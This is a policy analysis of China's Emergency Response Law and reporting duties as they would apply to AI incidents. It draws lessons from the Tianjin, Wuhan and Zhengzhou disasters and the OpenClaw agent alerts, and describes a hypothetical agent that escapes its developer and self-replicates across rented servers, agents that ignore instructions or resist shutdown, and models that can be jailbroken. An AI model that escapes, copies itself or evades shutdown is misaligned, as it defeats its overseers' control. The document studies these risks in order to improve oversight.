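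Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities, but it did not disclose the results. Keeping some details private is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helps with a weapon could itself be dangerous. Giving the results to the authorities in confidence would be enough for monitoring. If companies did neither, officials consulting experts under article 62 would have little to show them.

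State-affiliated researchers can fill some of the gap for published models, which anyone can test. In November 2025 CAICT, the academy under the industry ministry, released tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the academy rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one controllable. When the testers had models write code from plain-language requests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used more advanced tricks to bypass their safeguards.

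A monitoring network for AI would need measurements like these, but they came after the models were public. The academy's accompanying report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because this seemed unlikely in the near term, though it recommended long-term monitoring. After the escapes of 2026, that estimate of the likelihood looks too low.

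### The OpenClaw alerts

In early 2026 the authorities had to deal with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that was spreading quickly. It can manage a user's email, book restaurants and check in for flights without step-by-step instructions. It appeared in November 2025 and became so popular in China that people called using it "raising the lobster", according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

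The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first warning on 5 February, within about three months of OpenClaw's launch, reporting that some users were running it with weak security settings. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* notes that the ministry told organisations to check which of their systems were open to the internet and to control access better, but did not ban the software. Zhang and colleagues quote a February notice from the ministry's vulnerability database, which warned that the agent's "blurred trust boundaries" and its ability to act continuously on its own could lead to unauthorised operations.

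More warnings followed in March. On 10 March the national cyber emergency response team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). The agent might also misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and malicious plugins could give attackers control of a user's computer (Global Times, *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral*, 2026). A day later the industry ministry's database published "six dos and six don'ts", which included installing official updates and giving the agent no more access than it needs (Caixin, *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026).

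Other agencies followed with advice for their own fields. A cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security issued an alert on 13 March. GMT8 Press' *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026) reports that a national research centre for industrial information security warned factories about the agent around the same date. The Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for users on 17 March, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China released joint guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

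Most of this was ordinary cybersecurity advice about passwords, plugins and exposed computers. In its alert, the police centre also warned that agents might exceed their permissions, ignore users' instructions, delete data or take over a user's device, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). That is at least a mild version of the loss-of-control problem, although a user who can still switch the agent off has not fully lost control.

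The authorities do not seem to have used the Law's warning system for any of these notices. Article 64 requires an alert to state its category, level, starting time and likely area of effect, among other things, but news accounts of the OpenClaw notices mention no colour or level. The article also makes local governments responsible for issuing alerts, whereas these notices came from ministries, technical centres and an industry association. The title of the vulnerability database's February notice contains *yujing*, the Law's word for "warning", but using the word does not put an area into a formal warning period.

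Cybersecurity does have colour warnings. The national plan for cybersecurity incidents has four warning levels, according to Hi-Network's *China introduces emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents* (2023), and the city of Guangyuan's trial plan sets out one response to red warnings, another to orange, and a third to yellow and blue. The OpenClaw notices look more like ordinary cybersecurity regulation than warnings under these plans. One such regulation, the industry ministry's 2017 measures on internet security threats, is based on the Cybersecurity Law and covers both actual incidents and weaknesses that may harm the public. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on those measures for OpenClaw.

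An agency can issue a technical notice quickly because it does not first have to decide which of the four categories a problem belongs to or how many people it might hurt. But a notice does not require a local government to start its emergency plan or have specialists keep reassessing the danger, as even a blue alert would. The authorities can add binding measures separately, as central regulators did when they restricted OpenClaw at government agencies and state-owned companies. A colour alert would probably have been excessive for OpenClaw, whose main fault was poor default settings.

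The episode shows that Chinese agencies can notice a risky AI product and warn people about it within months, before any catastrophe. But OpenClaw was easy to notice because it was famous, its code was public, and anyone scanning the internet could see many of its installations. The copies in Case A might look like any other customer's programs on a rented server, and someone running the Case B model on a home computer would leave no trace online.

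Cloud providers have the best chance of spotting the copies in Case A. The March guidelines, as Cui reports them, call for these companies to assess their security, strengthen their servers and protect their supply chains and data. Those steps would help keep attackers out, but a provider that followed all of them could still rent a server to an escaped agent that paid for it.

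## How information failed in Tianjin, Wuhan and Zhengzhou

A company that noticed an escaped AI agent would still have to tell the government, and the government would have to pass the news on and act on it. A different one of these steps failed in each of three Chinese disasters. In Tianjin in 2015, a company hid what it was storing. In Wuhan in 2019 and 2020, local officials held back what doctors had told them. In Zhengzhou in 2021, the warnings reached the city government, which carried on much as usual.

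### Tianjin: a company hides the hazard

At 22:51 on 12 August 2015, a fire broke out in the port of Tianjin at a dangerous-goods warehouse run by Ruihai, a private company. The port's fire brigade, based across the road, arrived within five minutes. Its commander asked Ruihai's staff what was burning, but none of them knew. The main account is the State Council's investigation report, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016).

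Stacked containers blocked the lane, so the fire engines could not get close. The crews sprayed the neighbouring containers to cool them, then pulled back from the heat and kept spraying from outside the yard. The city's fire headquarters contacted the port brigade three times to ask about the fire. Together, the two services sent 200 people and 36 engines. At 23:34 the yard exploded twice, 31 seconds apart. The second explosion had the force of about 430 tonnes of TNT. The disaster killed 165 people, 110 of them firefighters or police, and left eight missing.

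The fire had started in a container of nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that can ignite by itself once it dries out. The fire then spread to ammonium nitrate, which explodes at high temperatures. Ruihai had 800 tonnes of it in the yard, although port rules forbade storing it there and required companies to move it straight on or off the ship.

Government computers held much of the information the commander needed. The investigators reconstructed the contents of the yard mainly from customs data recorded at 16:00 that day, almost seven hours before the fire. But the agencies that dealt with dangerous chemicals had not connected their systems, and China had no national database of these chemicals. Even the customs data might not have been enough, because the investigators had to rely on police interviews to establish how much ammonium nitrate was in the yard.

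Some people at Ruihai did know roughly what was there. A few days after the fire, Zhengzhou Evening News (2015) quoted an executive who had been asleep in the office when it began. The executive recalled 20 or 30 containers of nitrates where the fire started, including about ten that each held 20 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. That would be about 200 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a quarter of what the investigators found.

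Ruihai's official paperwork was also misleading. The company received a licence for ordinary goods in January 2013. From that April, the city's port authority let it handle dangerous goods under approval letters, a method the authority used for no other company. The letters lapsed twice, and Ruihai traded for 11 months in total without a letter or a licence for dangerous goods. It obtained that licence on 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the fire, so anyone who checked that summer would have found its papers in order.

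The planning permit also obscured the hazard by calling the buildings "Warehouse 1" and "Warehouse 2", although the attached drawing labelled them as stores for dangerous goods. A local work-safety office knew that Ruihai stored chemicals but supervised it as an ordinary trading business. Ruihai never registered its major hazards with the port authority, although the rules required it to. The port's fire brigade visited the company many times but never entered the customs-controlled yard where the fire later started.

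Some officials were corrupt, not just misled by the record. The investigators found that one of Ruihai's owners had won over two port officials with money, shopping cards, meals and golf. The other owner's father had been the port's police chief. But the false record also affected people who were not involved in the corruption, including the firefighters. The property company Vanke said it had bought land nearby in 2010, when the surrounding buildings were ordinary warehouses, and that it never learned of the conversion. Its nearest homes were about 560 metres from the site, although the rules required at least 1,000.

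The city's first press conferences did not clear up the confusion. On 13 August, 17 hours after the explosions, Wen Wurui, head of the environmental bureau, said that pollution was below industrial limits and that six standard air pollutants were within their normal range. Science and Technology Daily (2015) pointed out that China's air-quality network could measure only those six, which include fine dust and ozone but not cyanide. The newspaper also cited a 2014 environmental file that listed sodium cyanide, which is extremely poisonous, among the goods the warehouse was designed to hold. Investigators later found that hydrogen cyanide and other pollutants had exceeded the limits outside the blast area, including at one place five kilometres away, though they found no deaths from poisoning.

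At another press conference, which Zhengzhou Evening News reported on 15 August, Gao Huaiyou, a deputy head of the city's work-safety bureau, said the city still could not list the chemicals. Gao said that goods passed through the warehouse constantly, the blast had wrecked the office where the company kept its records, and the managers contradicted one another. These were fair reasons, but they also showed that the authorities had no reliable list of their own. Gao was hardly a neutral witness, since investigators later faulted the bureau, among other agencies. Prosecutors ordered Gao's arrest that September.

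Accounts differ on how much the agencies mattered. Lu, Fu and Xue (2017), in *天津港“8·12”危险品仓库火灾爆炸事故行为原因研究*, traced the disaster mainly to Ruihai's own management and found that outside causes had only a weak influence. The State Council's report describes the failings of more than a dozen public bodies. Lu and colleagues may be right about why the fire started, but their view explains less convincingly why the firefighters knew so little, because the brigade could have learned a good deal from a single inspection of the yard.

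### Wuhan: local officials filter the reports

In Wuhan the people closest to the danger did report it. In 2004, after SARS, China opened an online network that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre, so that reports no longer had to pass through each level of government. The network worked well for familiar diseases, which a doctor could identify and enter. For a new disease, the hospital first had to decide that it was seeing "pneumonia of unknown cause", which gave local officials a chance to intervene.

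On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a provincial hospital in Wuhan, reported several unusual pneumonia cases to the district's disease control centre. Three days later, the city's health commission told hospitals in internal notices to look for similar cases and to release no information without permission. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national network. It also reported that health authorities in Beijing learned of the outbreak only after somebody leaked two internal documents online.

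Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, was one of those who spread the news informally. On 30 December, he told a private chat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS. He then added that the illness involved a coronavirus whose type was still uncertain. He asked the group not to pass the message on, but screenshots spread. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they had Li sign a reprimand for making false statements. Li caught the virus at work and died on 7 February, aged 33.

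Ai Fen, who ran the same hospital's emergency department, had shared the laboratory report that prompted Li's message. Ai later told the Chinese magazine *Renwu* that hospital managers had reprimanded her harshly. The treatment of these doctors probably mattered more because it showed other doctors in Wuhan the risk of speaking than because it stopped a few messages.

In March 2020 investigators from the National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, concluded that the police had been wrong to reprimand Li. The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. Li's message was technically inaccurate, because the disease was a close relative of SARS rather than SARS itself, but a colleague who took it literally would still have put on a mask, which was the right thing to do.

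Meanwhile the city kept reassuring the public. On 31 December it announced 27 cases and said there was no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Its count of confirmed cases stayed at 41 for several days in mid-January, while the provincial legislature held its annual session. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people. The authorities closed off Wuhan three days later.

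Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted on state television on 27 January that the city had not disclosed information promptly, but said that a local government could do so only once it had authorisation. His claim had some legal basis. The infectious diseases law then in force made the national health authority responsible for announcing outbreaks and allowed it to delegate that job to provinces, but did not mention cities. The Emergency Response Law of 2007, however, required the government handling an emergency to inform the public. A cautious mayor could reasonably have read the two laws together as a reason to wait.

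But no law prevented Wuhan from reporting cases to Beijing, and the national network existed for that purpose, so a lack of authority to inform the public does not explain why reports failed to get there. National officials also delayed. The Associated Press found that they had privately concluded by 14 January that the situation was grave, six days before the public warning. Better reporting from Wuhan would have given Beijing more time, though it is hard to be sure how Beijing would have used it.

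### Zhengzhou: the warnings do not trigger action

Zhengzhou is the capital of Henan province, in central China. On 20 July 2021 its main weather station recorded 624 millimetres of rain, nearly as much as the city normally gets in a year. The weather service issued its fifth red rainstorm warning at 16:01, according to *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022), Zhengzhou Daily's interview with the State Council's investigators. The city began its top-level response at 16:30.

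The 29-minute delay understates how late the response was. The weather service had issued its first red warning late the previous evening, more than 18 hours before the top-level response. In that time, the city held meetings and, at 11:00, raised its response from level four to level two. It reached level one that afternoon, and a headline in the next morning's Zhengzhou Daily presented the rise of three levels in five and a half hours as quick.

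It was too late for most of the victims in the hills west of the city. In the four smaller cities there that Zhengzhou administers, 251 people died or went missing. Flash floods and swollen rivers swept away 156 of them. The investigators found that more than 90 percent of the 251 losses occurred between 13:00 and 15:00. In the main urban area, where another 129 people died or went missing, residents had gone to work as usual. The investigators thought a red warning required the city to close schools and businesses and call off gatherings, but it had not done so. Fourteen people died in a flooded underground train. According to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*, six more drowned in a road tunnel that officials did not close until 16:16, when water was already pouring in.

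The investigators gave several reasons for the delay:

- The city's leaders assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main dangers were the Yellow River and the reservoirs. They took no decisive action on 17 and 18 July, although the central and provincial governments had told them to prepare.
- The city had no effective procedure for turning a forecast into a flood response. It did not even go to level one when a reservoir was in serious danger, which its own rules required.
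- Four separate command bodies shared responsibility for floods, bad weather and landslides, and the main one had four offices under it.
- At the critical time the leaders were out visiting trouble spots, where some ran into each other and others got stuck on the road. Nobody senior was at the command centre, so nobody had an overall picture.

After the flood, the city also underreported its deaths. Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021) puts Zhengzhou's official toll at 51 or more as of 23 July. Sixth Tone notes that more than a week after the flood, the city had reported only 97 deaths to its superiors. According to Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood*, the count for the whole province then rose from 99 to 302 in three days, and the State Council opened its investigation. DW's *Death toll in China floods rises to 302* (2021) reports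 that officials still listed another 50 people as missing on 2 August. The final figure for Henan was 398 dead or missing, including 380 in Zhengzhou.

The investigators concluded that officials had concealed 139 deaths and disappearances at various stages. The city government concealed 75, county-level governments 49, and townships and urban subdistricts 15. The State Council's English summary adds that the authorities did not count casualties daily, as they should have, and deliberately obstructed reports. In one town, floodwater reached molten aluminium at a factory and caused an explosion that killed five people. The town's leaders misreported the cause of death and compensated the families with money meant for rebuilding.

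Zhengzhou had two separate failures. The late response led to deaths, and officials then gave a false count of the dead. This mainly protected the officials, though it could also have misled the provincial and central authorities about how much help the city needed.

### Incentives, authority and uncertainty

The most common explanation for such behaviour is that officials lose more by reporting bad news than by withholding it. The best quantitative evidence comes from *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017), which studied a Chinese programme that from 2004 set each province a ceiling for accidental deaths and hurt the promotion prospects of officials who exceeded it. Far fewer provinces reported totals just above their ceilings than just below them, which suggests that officials were adjusting the numbers. But deaths also fell more in provinces that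 tied promotions to safety, so pressure on officials may have both saved lives and corrupted the statistics.

Zhengzhou's hidden deaths fit this explanation very well. By late July the deaths involved no scientific uncertainty, and the city didn't need anyone's permission to report them to the province. All three levels of local government hid deaths, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as fear of blame.

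The slow response on 20 July is harder to explain by incentives, because a flood with hundreds of deaths was very bad for the officials too. Uncertainty seems to have mattered more. *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) found that every global forecasting model in operational use had failed to predict how heavy the worst rain would be or where it would fall. On the day, local weather experts called the rainfall a once-in-a-thousand-years event. Their records began only in 1951, so the exact figure is doubtful, but nobody in the city government had seen anything like it.

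Still, officials could have acted without a perfect forecast. By 15:00 on 20 July, an hour before the fifth red warning, nine weather stations in Henan had broken their daily rainfall records. The investigators said they had separated what nobody could have prevented from what officials failed to do, lack of ability from irresponsibility, and missing rules from ignored ones. They blamed the scale of the flooding partly on the extreme rain and years of neglected drainage, but they also found serious failings by the city's leaders. The authorities later disciplined 89 public employees and, separately, demoted the city's Party secretary.

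The dispute over Wuhan is about what doctors and officials could have known. *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia* (Li, Guan et al., 2020) examined the first 425 confirmed cases and found evidence of spread between close contacts from the middle of December. When the paper appeared at the end of January, many Chinese readers took it as proof of a cover-up. Its defenders answered that the researchers had worked out the pattern afterwards, from cases that nobody could have put together in December. That seems a good defence of the scientists, but it is a weaker one for the local officials, because keeping cases out of the network made the pattern harder for anyone to see.

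Each of the three explanations therefore seems partly right. Incentives best explain the false numbers, unclear authority explains part of the public silence in Wuhan, and uncertainty accounts for some of the early hesitation in both cities. These causes can also reinforce one another, since an official who fears blame will find it easy to decide that the evidence is not yet good enough.

Punishment alone is unlikely to solve the problem. It may make officials prepare better, but once something has gone wrong, it gives them another reason to hide it, as the Institute of Medicine warned after SARS. Changhao Wei notes that the 2024 revision of the Law bars officials from telling others to conceal information. Such a ban would help a subordinate who wanted to report an emergency, but not a superior who honestly doubted whether there was one.

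### What an AI developer and its local government could repeat

No Chinese AI company has had a disaster like these, so the comparison is an inference. All three failures could happen again with AI, but Tianjin's seems the most likely.

A developer knows far more about its models than outsiders, who can't see any physical sign that a model is dangerous. In Case A, where an agent copies itself to rented servers, officials would first ask the company what the agent can do, which passwords it holds and where its copies are. The engineer on duty at night might be as little help as Ruihai's staff were. This could happen even at an honest company, because developers often discover what their models can do only by testing them.

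The paperwork on AI models could also fail in the same way. A company might register a model as a customer-service chatbot and later let it run programs and spend money, while the official file still described a chatbot. Registration applies to services for the public, so it would miss models that a company uses only internally, much as the port's firefighters never entered the customs yard. The useful records might again be scattered, with the model's file at the cyberspace office, the server logs at several cloud companies and the test results at the developer.

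In Case B, where a published model turns out to help novices work towards a biological weapon, the developer would have a strong motive to keep quiet. But unlike Ruihai's neighbours, who could not check what was in its containers, anyone with the model's weights can run their own tests, so the developer could not count on keeping the danger secret.

A local government that learned of an AI incident could withhold the information, as Wuhan did. Tianjin's investigators accused the city of putting growth before safety, and a city such as Hangzhou has much to lose if one of its best-known AI companies faces a national inquiry. Officials could also tell themselves that they were only waiting for better evidence. Zhou's excuse would be stronger for AI than it was for pneumonia, because neither the Law nor the 2025 Overall Plan names an authority to announce an AI incident. An engineer who warned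 former classmates about a model might then be reprimanded by police, as Li was.

One city would have difficulty hiding Case A for long, though, because the copies are in three provinces and abroad. A data centre operator elsewhere might notice them and report to its own government. In Case B, the developer and the city might be the only ones to know, at least for the first few weeks, so the information would be easier to withhold locally.

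A failure like Zhengzhou's could happen in an AI emergency even if both the company and the city were honest. Zhengzhou's weather service had rain measurements and colour-coded warnings, but the city still did not act on them. For an AI agent, officials would have no agreed measurements and little experience. Closing data centres would also cut off businesses that had nothing to do with the agent, so an official would want to be fairly sure before ordering it. But if the agent's copies doubled every six hours, there would be eight times as many after 18 hours, roughly how long Zhengzhou took to get from its first red warning to its top-level response.

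## Reporting duties since 2024 and how an AI incident would travel upward

In 2019 Wuhan's hospitals had an online link to the national disease control centre, but local officials kept cases off it. When legislators revised the Law after the pandemic, they widened the duty to report and banned interference with reports. The table compares Wei's text of the 2024 Law with the NPC Standing Committee's English text of the 2007 version.

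| Subject | 2007 Law | 2024 Law |
|---|---|---|
| What people must report | Emergencies they learn about | Emergencies, and abnormal signs that may lead to one |
| What the recipient must do | Not specified | Check and handle the report at once, or pass it on |
| Skipping a level of government | Allowed when necessary | Allowed when necessary |
| Online or automatic reporting | Not mentioned | Compulsory where the means exist |
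| Whom a department must tell | Other departments of the same government | Also the department one level up |
| Interference | Bans late, false, concealed and incomplete reports | Also bans telling others to delay, falsify or conceal, and obstructing their reports |
| Complaints about neglected duties | Not mentioned | A right to complain, with confidentiality |
| Largest fine for an organisation | 200,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |

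### From the first witness to the county government

Under article 60, anyone who discovers an emergency, or "abnormal circumstances" that may lead to one, must report it immediately. The report can go to the local government, the department in charge or a designated specialist institution.

The wording on abnormal circumstances, added to the bill in December 2023, is probably the most useful change for AI. An engineer who finds an agent running on a server where nobody put it can report it without first classifying the problem. But the Law does not define "abnormal", and engineers who test AI agents presumably see odd behaviour quite often. Without guidance, they could report everything or nothing.

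The company has a separate duty under article 78. An organisation where an accident or public health incident occurs must immediately act to stop the harm from spreading and, at the same time, report to the county government, so it cannot finish its own investigation first. This duty dates from 2007 and begins only once an incident has occurred. Article 35 requires organisations to report possible incidents, but only those that might happen within the organisation itself. It would not cover an attack elsewhere that a stranger planned using a company's published model.

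Under the 2025 Overall Plan, the organisation must report truthfully, ask for any help it needs and send updates. Anyone else who learns of an emergency should call 110, the police number, or use another channel. A report should mainly cover the time and place, the source of the information, the nature of the incident, its effects and damage, the dead, injured and missing, the likely course of events, and the measures already taken.

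This list works well for a factory fire. Someone reporting a runaway agent would have no single location to give and no casualties to count, and the list does not cover what the agent can do. Officials can ask for more, since the list is not exhaustive, but a police operator who took such a call at night might not know whom to tell.

### From the county to Beijing

Article 17 requires the county government to report an emergency immediately to the next level up. A district of Hangzhou ranks as a county, so its report would normally go to the city, then to Zhejiang province, and then to the State Council. The district may skip a level "when necessary", as it could under the 2007 Law, but the official who decides may not want to embarrass a superior by going over their head.

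The 2024 text adds that, where the means exist, the county must use online direct reporting or automatic rapid reporting. Articles 64 and 69 repeat this for warnings and for public security incidents. Automatic reporting presumably suits instruments such as seismometers, which can send a reading without anyone's approval. The Law does not require anyone to build such a system for a new hazard, so if none exists for AI, the county can report in the usual way.

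Under article 61, a department that learns of an emergency must now tell the department above it as well as its colleagues in the same government. To suppress a report, a district leader would therefore have to silence the district's specialists too, which the same article forbids. Changhao Wei describes this ban on interference as a rule for government officials, while China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) summarises the legislature's explanation without saying whom the ban covers. The law itself refers to "relevant organisations and people", which seems broad enough to include a company manager who tells an engineer to keep quiet.

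Under the 2025 Overall Plan, a district must immediately report an AI incident that could become major, whatever its grade and even if it has caused no deaths or losses.

Neither the Law nor the published text of the plan sets a deadline in hours for any of these reports. The 2005 plan gave officials four hours to report the most serious incidents to the State Council. A requirement to report "immediately" is stricter on paper, but it is harder to prove that an official who took several hours to check the facts has broken it.

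### Penalties for silence

Under Article 95, officials in local governments and their departments can be disciplined on nine grounds. One applies to officials who report late, falsely or incompletely, conceal information, tell others to do any of these things, or obstruct others' reports. The misconduct must have had consequences, so an official who hid a near miss might escape discipline under this article.

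The final text also adds a requirement, absent from both drafts, that whoever decides the punishment consider the cause and consequences of the emergency, how officials handled it, and how far the person was at fault. This should reassure an official who makes an honest mistake about an unfamiliar danger, and most officials would be in that position in their first AI emergency.

Article 96 punishes organisations. The authorities can close the business, suspend or revoke its licences and fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan (about 140,000 US dollars) in especially serious cases. It has four grounds:

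- The organisation failed to take the required precautions, and a relatively major or worse incident followed.
- It failed to remove a danger it had discovered, with the same result.
- It neglected its emergency supplies or equipment, and this led to such an incident or made the harm worse.
- It failed to organise rescue work promptly after an incident, with serious consequences.

None of these is about reporting. The Law's other penalties do not fill the gap:

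- Article 97 punishes fabricating and spreading false information, which might catch a company that lied but not one that kept quiet.
- Article 98 punishes disobeying an official order, but officials who have not heard of an incident will not order anyone to explain it.
- Article 102 refers to penalties under policing and criminal law, and does not make lateness an offence.

The Law does not punish a company merely for reporting late. A company that reports late could still be liable for damage under article 100 if its breach of the Law made an emergency worse. Other statutes may impose their own penalties.

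The fines are small for a leading AI developer, but losing a licence would be a serious penalty. The 2021 draft was much tougher, with a minimum fine of 1 million yuan and no maximum.

The ground about discovered dangers could also discourage careful testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model takes on a legal risk that a competitor may avoid by not looking for one. If the weights are already public, the developer also can't remove the danger. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to put as little as possible in writing.

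### Protection for people who report

Article 9 gives everyone the right to complain when somebody neglects an emergency duty. The authorities must publish a single way to complain, investigate promptly, tell the complainant the result and keep their identity confidential. Under both drafts, these complaints went to a higher level of government. The final text mentions only "relevant" governments and departments, so a complaint about a district could go to an office in that district.

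An engineer's protection would depend on how they worded their message. The Law would not guarantee confidentiality if they reported a dangerous model under article 60, but it would under article 9 if they complained that their employer had failed to report the model. This assumes that article 9 covers companies, which it probably does, since both drafts listed "relevant organisations" as possible targets of a complaint and the final wording is general.

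Confidentiality would not help much if only four people had seen the test result. The Law does not specifically ban dismissing an employee who reports, and none of the nine grounds in article 95 covers an official who leaks a complainant's name. The Law also does not expressly protect someone who raises a false alarm in good faith, though such a person should be safe because article 97 punishes only fabrication and knowing falsehood.

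### Faster channels for disease and cyber incidents

China's Public Health Emergency Response Law, which took effect on 1 November 2025, requires medical institutions and their staff to report an actual or possible public health emergency through the online network within two hours. Laboratories must tell the local disease control centre within two hours. Everyone else must report immediately, for example by calling a hotline.

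The centre must then investigate at once. If it finds an actual or possible emergency, it informs local health officials and the disease control centre above it. The health officials must immediately tell their own government, their superiors and the national health authorities. The national authorities therefore don't have to wait for the city and the province to forward the report.

This law also protects people who report. Under article 32, they are not legally liable if an investigation finds there was no emergency, and article 34 forbids anyone to interfere with a report. Wang Yue, a professor of medical ethics and law at Peking University, argues in Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) that the reporting provisions encourage people to come forward early.

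That is probably right for a doctor who is unsure what a cluster of cases means. It is less clear whether article 32 would have protected Li Wenliang, who warned former classmates rather than the authorities. A hospital can still delay by deciding that it has not yet "discovered" anything, although the national health authorities are to issue a standard listing what staff must report.

Unlike the general Law, the public health law penalises late reporting even if the delay harmed nobody. The authorities can warn a hospital or laboratory and fine it up to 100,000 yuan. They can also warn other organisations where an emergency occurs or may occur, and fine them 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the consequences are serious.

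Network operators have their own deadlines under measures that took effect on the same day. According to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, operators have one hour to report an incident that affects critical information infrastructure. Bodies under the central government have two hours, and other operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which has one more hour to tell the national office. An operator that does not yet understand the incident can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. The measures set up a hotline, 12387, and provide for heavier penalties when late reports cause serious harm and leniency for operators that report and respond properly. They apply only to incidents graded relatively major or above. According to the Cyberspace Administration's published answers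 about the measures, an incident must also harm a network, an information system, or the data or applications in it, and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the main duties to report come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### Case A: an agent spreads across servers

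The first person to notice Case A would probably be an engineer at the Hangzhou company or a technician at a firm that rents out servers. Article 60 would require either of them to report immediately, because an agent that copies itself without permission is abnormal and could lead to an emergency. If the escape counts as an accident, which is the best reading, article 78 would require the company to tell its district government as well.

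A report sent by the ordinary route would pass through the district, the city and the province. If each spent four hours checking it, the central government would receive it after 12 hours, by which time copies that doubled every six hours would have quadrupled. Under the cybersecurity measures, the provincial and national cyberspace offices could both know within five hours. The company could also send a partial report, which would help because it might need days to find out what the copies could do.

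However, the company grades the incident itself, as it would under TC260's guide, so it could grade it as ordinary and avoid the faster reporting channel. It would still have to report under articles 60 and 78, but the Law sets no fine for reporting a week late.

A server firm that became suspicious would report to its own local government, possibly in another province where officials had not heard of the company in Hangzhou. Officials might not connect the two reports until both reached Beijing. Operators of the servers abroad would generally have no duty to report to Chinese authorities.

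### Case B: a published model turns out to be dangerous

The developer's testers would probably be the first to discover that the model helps novices develop a biological weapon, unless an outside researcher found it earlier. It is much less certain that the developer would have to report the finding.

Article 78 does not apply, because no incident has occurred. The cybersecurity measures do not seem to apply either, since the model has not harmed any network or data. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) summarises China's reporting rules for AI. Under article 14 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that detects illegal content or misuse must promptly stop the output, correct the problem and inform the authorities. That could cover weapons instructions that appear in the developer's own chatbot, but it would not clearly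 cover a test result about a model that strangers are running on their own computers.

This leaves article 60, which does not require an incident to have happened. A regulator could argue that a model with this ability is an abnormal circumstance that may lead to an emergency. The developer could answer that the model has not changed since its release. The regulator's reading seems better, because the article is meant to bring in warnings early and covers discoveries by observers. But a company that preferred not to report could plausibly defend the narrower reading.

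A developer could also report its finding to the disease control centre under article 31 of the public health law, which requires anyone who discovers that a public health emergency may occur to report it. If the authorities then decided that there was no emergency, the developer could rely on article 32. No legislator seems to have had AI in mind when drafting these articles, and the centre's staff might be puzzled by a report about software, though some would understand pathogens.

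A developer that did not report a danger would probably face no penalty unless somebody carried out an attack. After an attack, when it was too late for a report to help, the authorities could accuse the developer of leaving a known danger in place, and victims could seek compensation.

### What a direct channel for AI developers would need

A direct channel would probably need new rules. These could go in a comprehensive AI law, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared, although AI legislation was in the legislature's work plans for both 2025 and 2026. The Cyberspace Administration could presumably act sooner by issuing its own measures, as it did for cybersecurity. The design below is an inference from the disease and cybersecurity channels.

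The channel would need a recipient with AI specialists on duty at all hours. CNCERT, the national cyber emergency response team, is a plausible choice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as one of the two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration that released China's AI safety framework, so it already works on these risks. For a case like the dangerous model, CNCERT would also need a way to reach pathogen experts quickly. The local government should receive the report at the same time, since it would have to send people to the company.

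Developers would need a list of events to report regardless of harm, severity grade or legal category. For loss of control, the list could include an agent running on machines that nobody assigned to it, or one that keeps working after being ordered to shut down. For dangerous capabilities, it could include a confirmed test result above a set threshold. Cloud companies and outside testing laboratories should also have to report, since either might notice a problem before the developer.

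The two kinds of event should have different deadlines. Two hours seems reasonable for an agent that is still spreading, as long as the company can send a partial report. The result of a capability test may take days to confirm, and a rushed report could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe foreign rules that allow more time for some incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

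Under the code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. A Chinese channel would need a similar rule, along with the public health law's protection for mistaken reports. Otherwise, the penalty for failing to fix a known danger would discourage companies from reporting it. Individual engineers would need to be able to report confidentially and without their employer's permission, and the rules would need to clearly ban firing them for it. Late reporting should also carry a penalty, even when the delay causes no harm. The maximum fine of 100,000 yuan for a hospital would be far too low for a large AI company.

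Reports about dangerous capabilities would need protection, because article 61 spreads emergency information among many departments. The first message could give the model's name, how widely people had downloaded it and the type of danger, but omit the method, which a few experts could examine in person.

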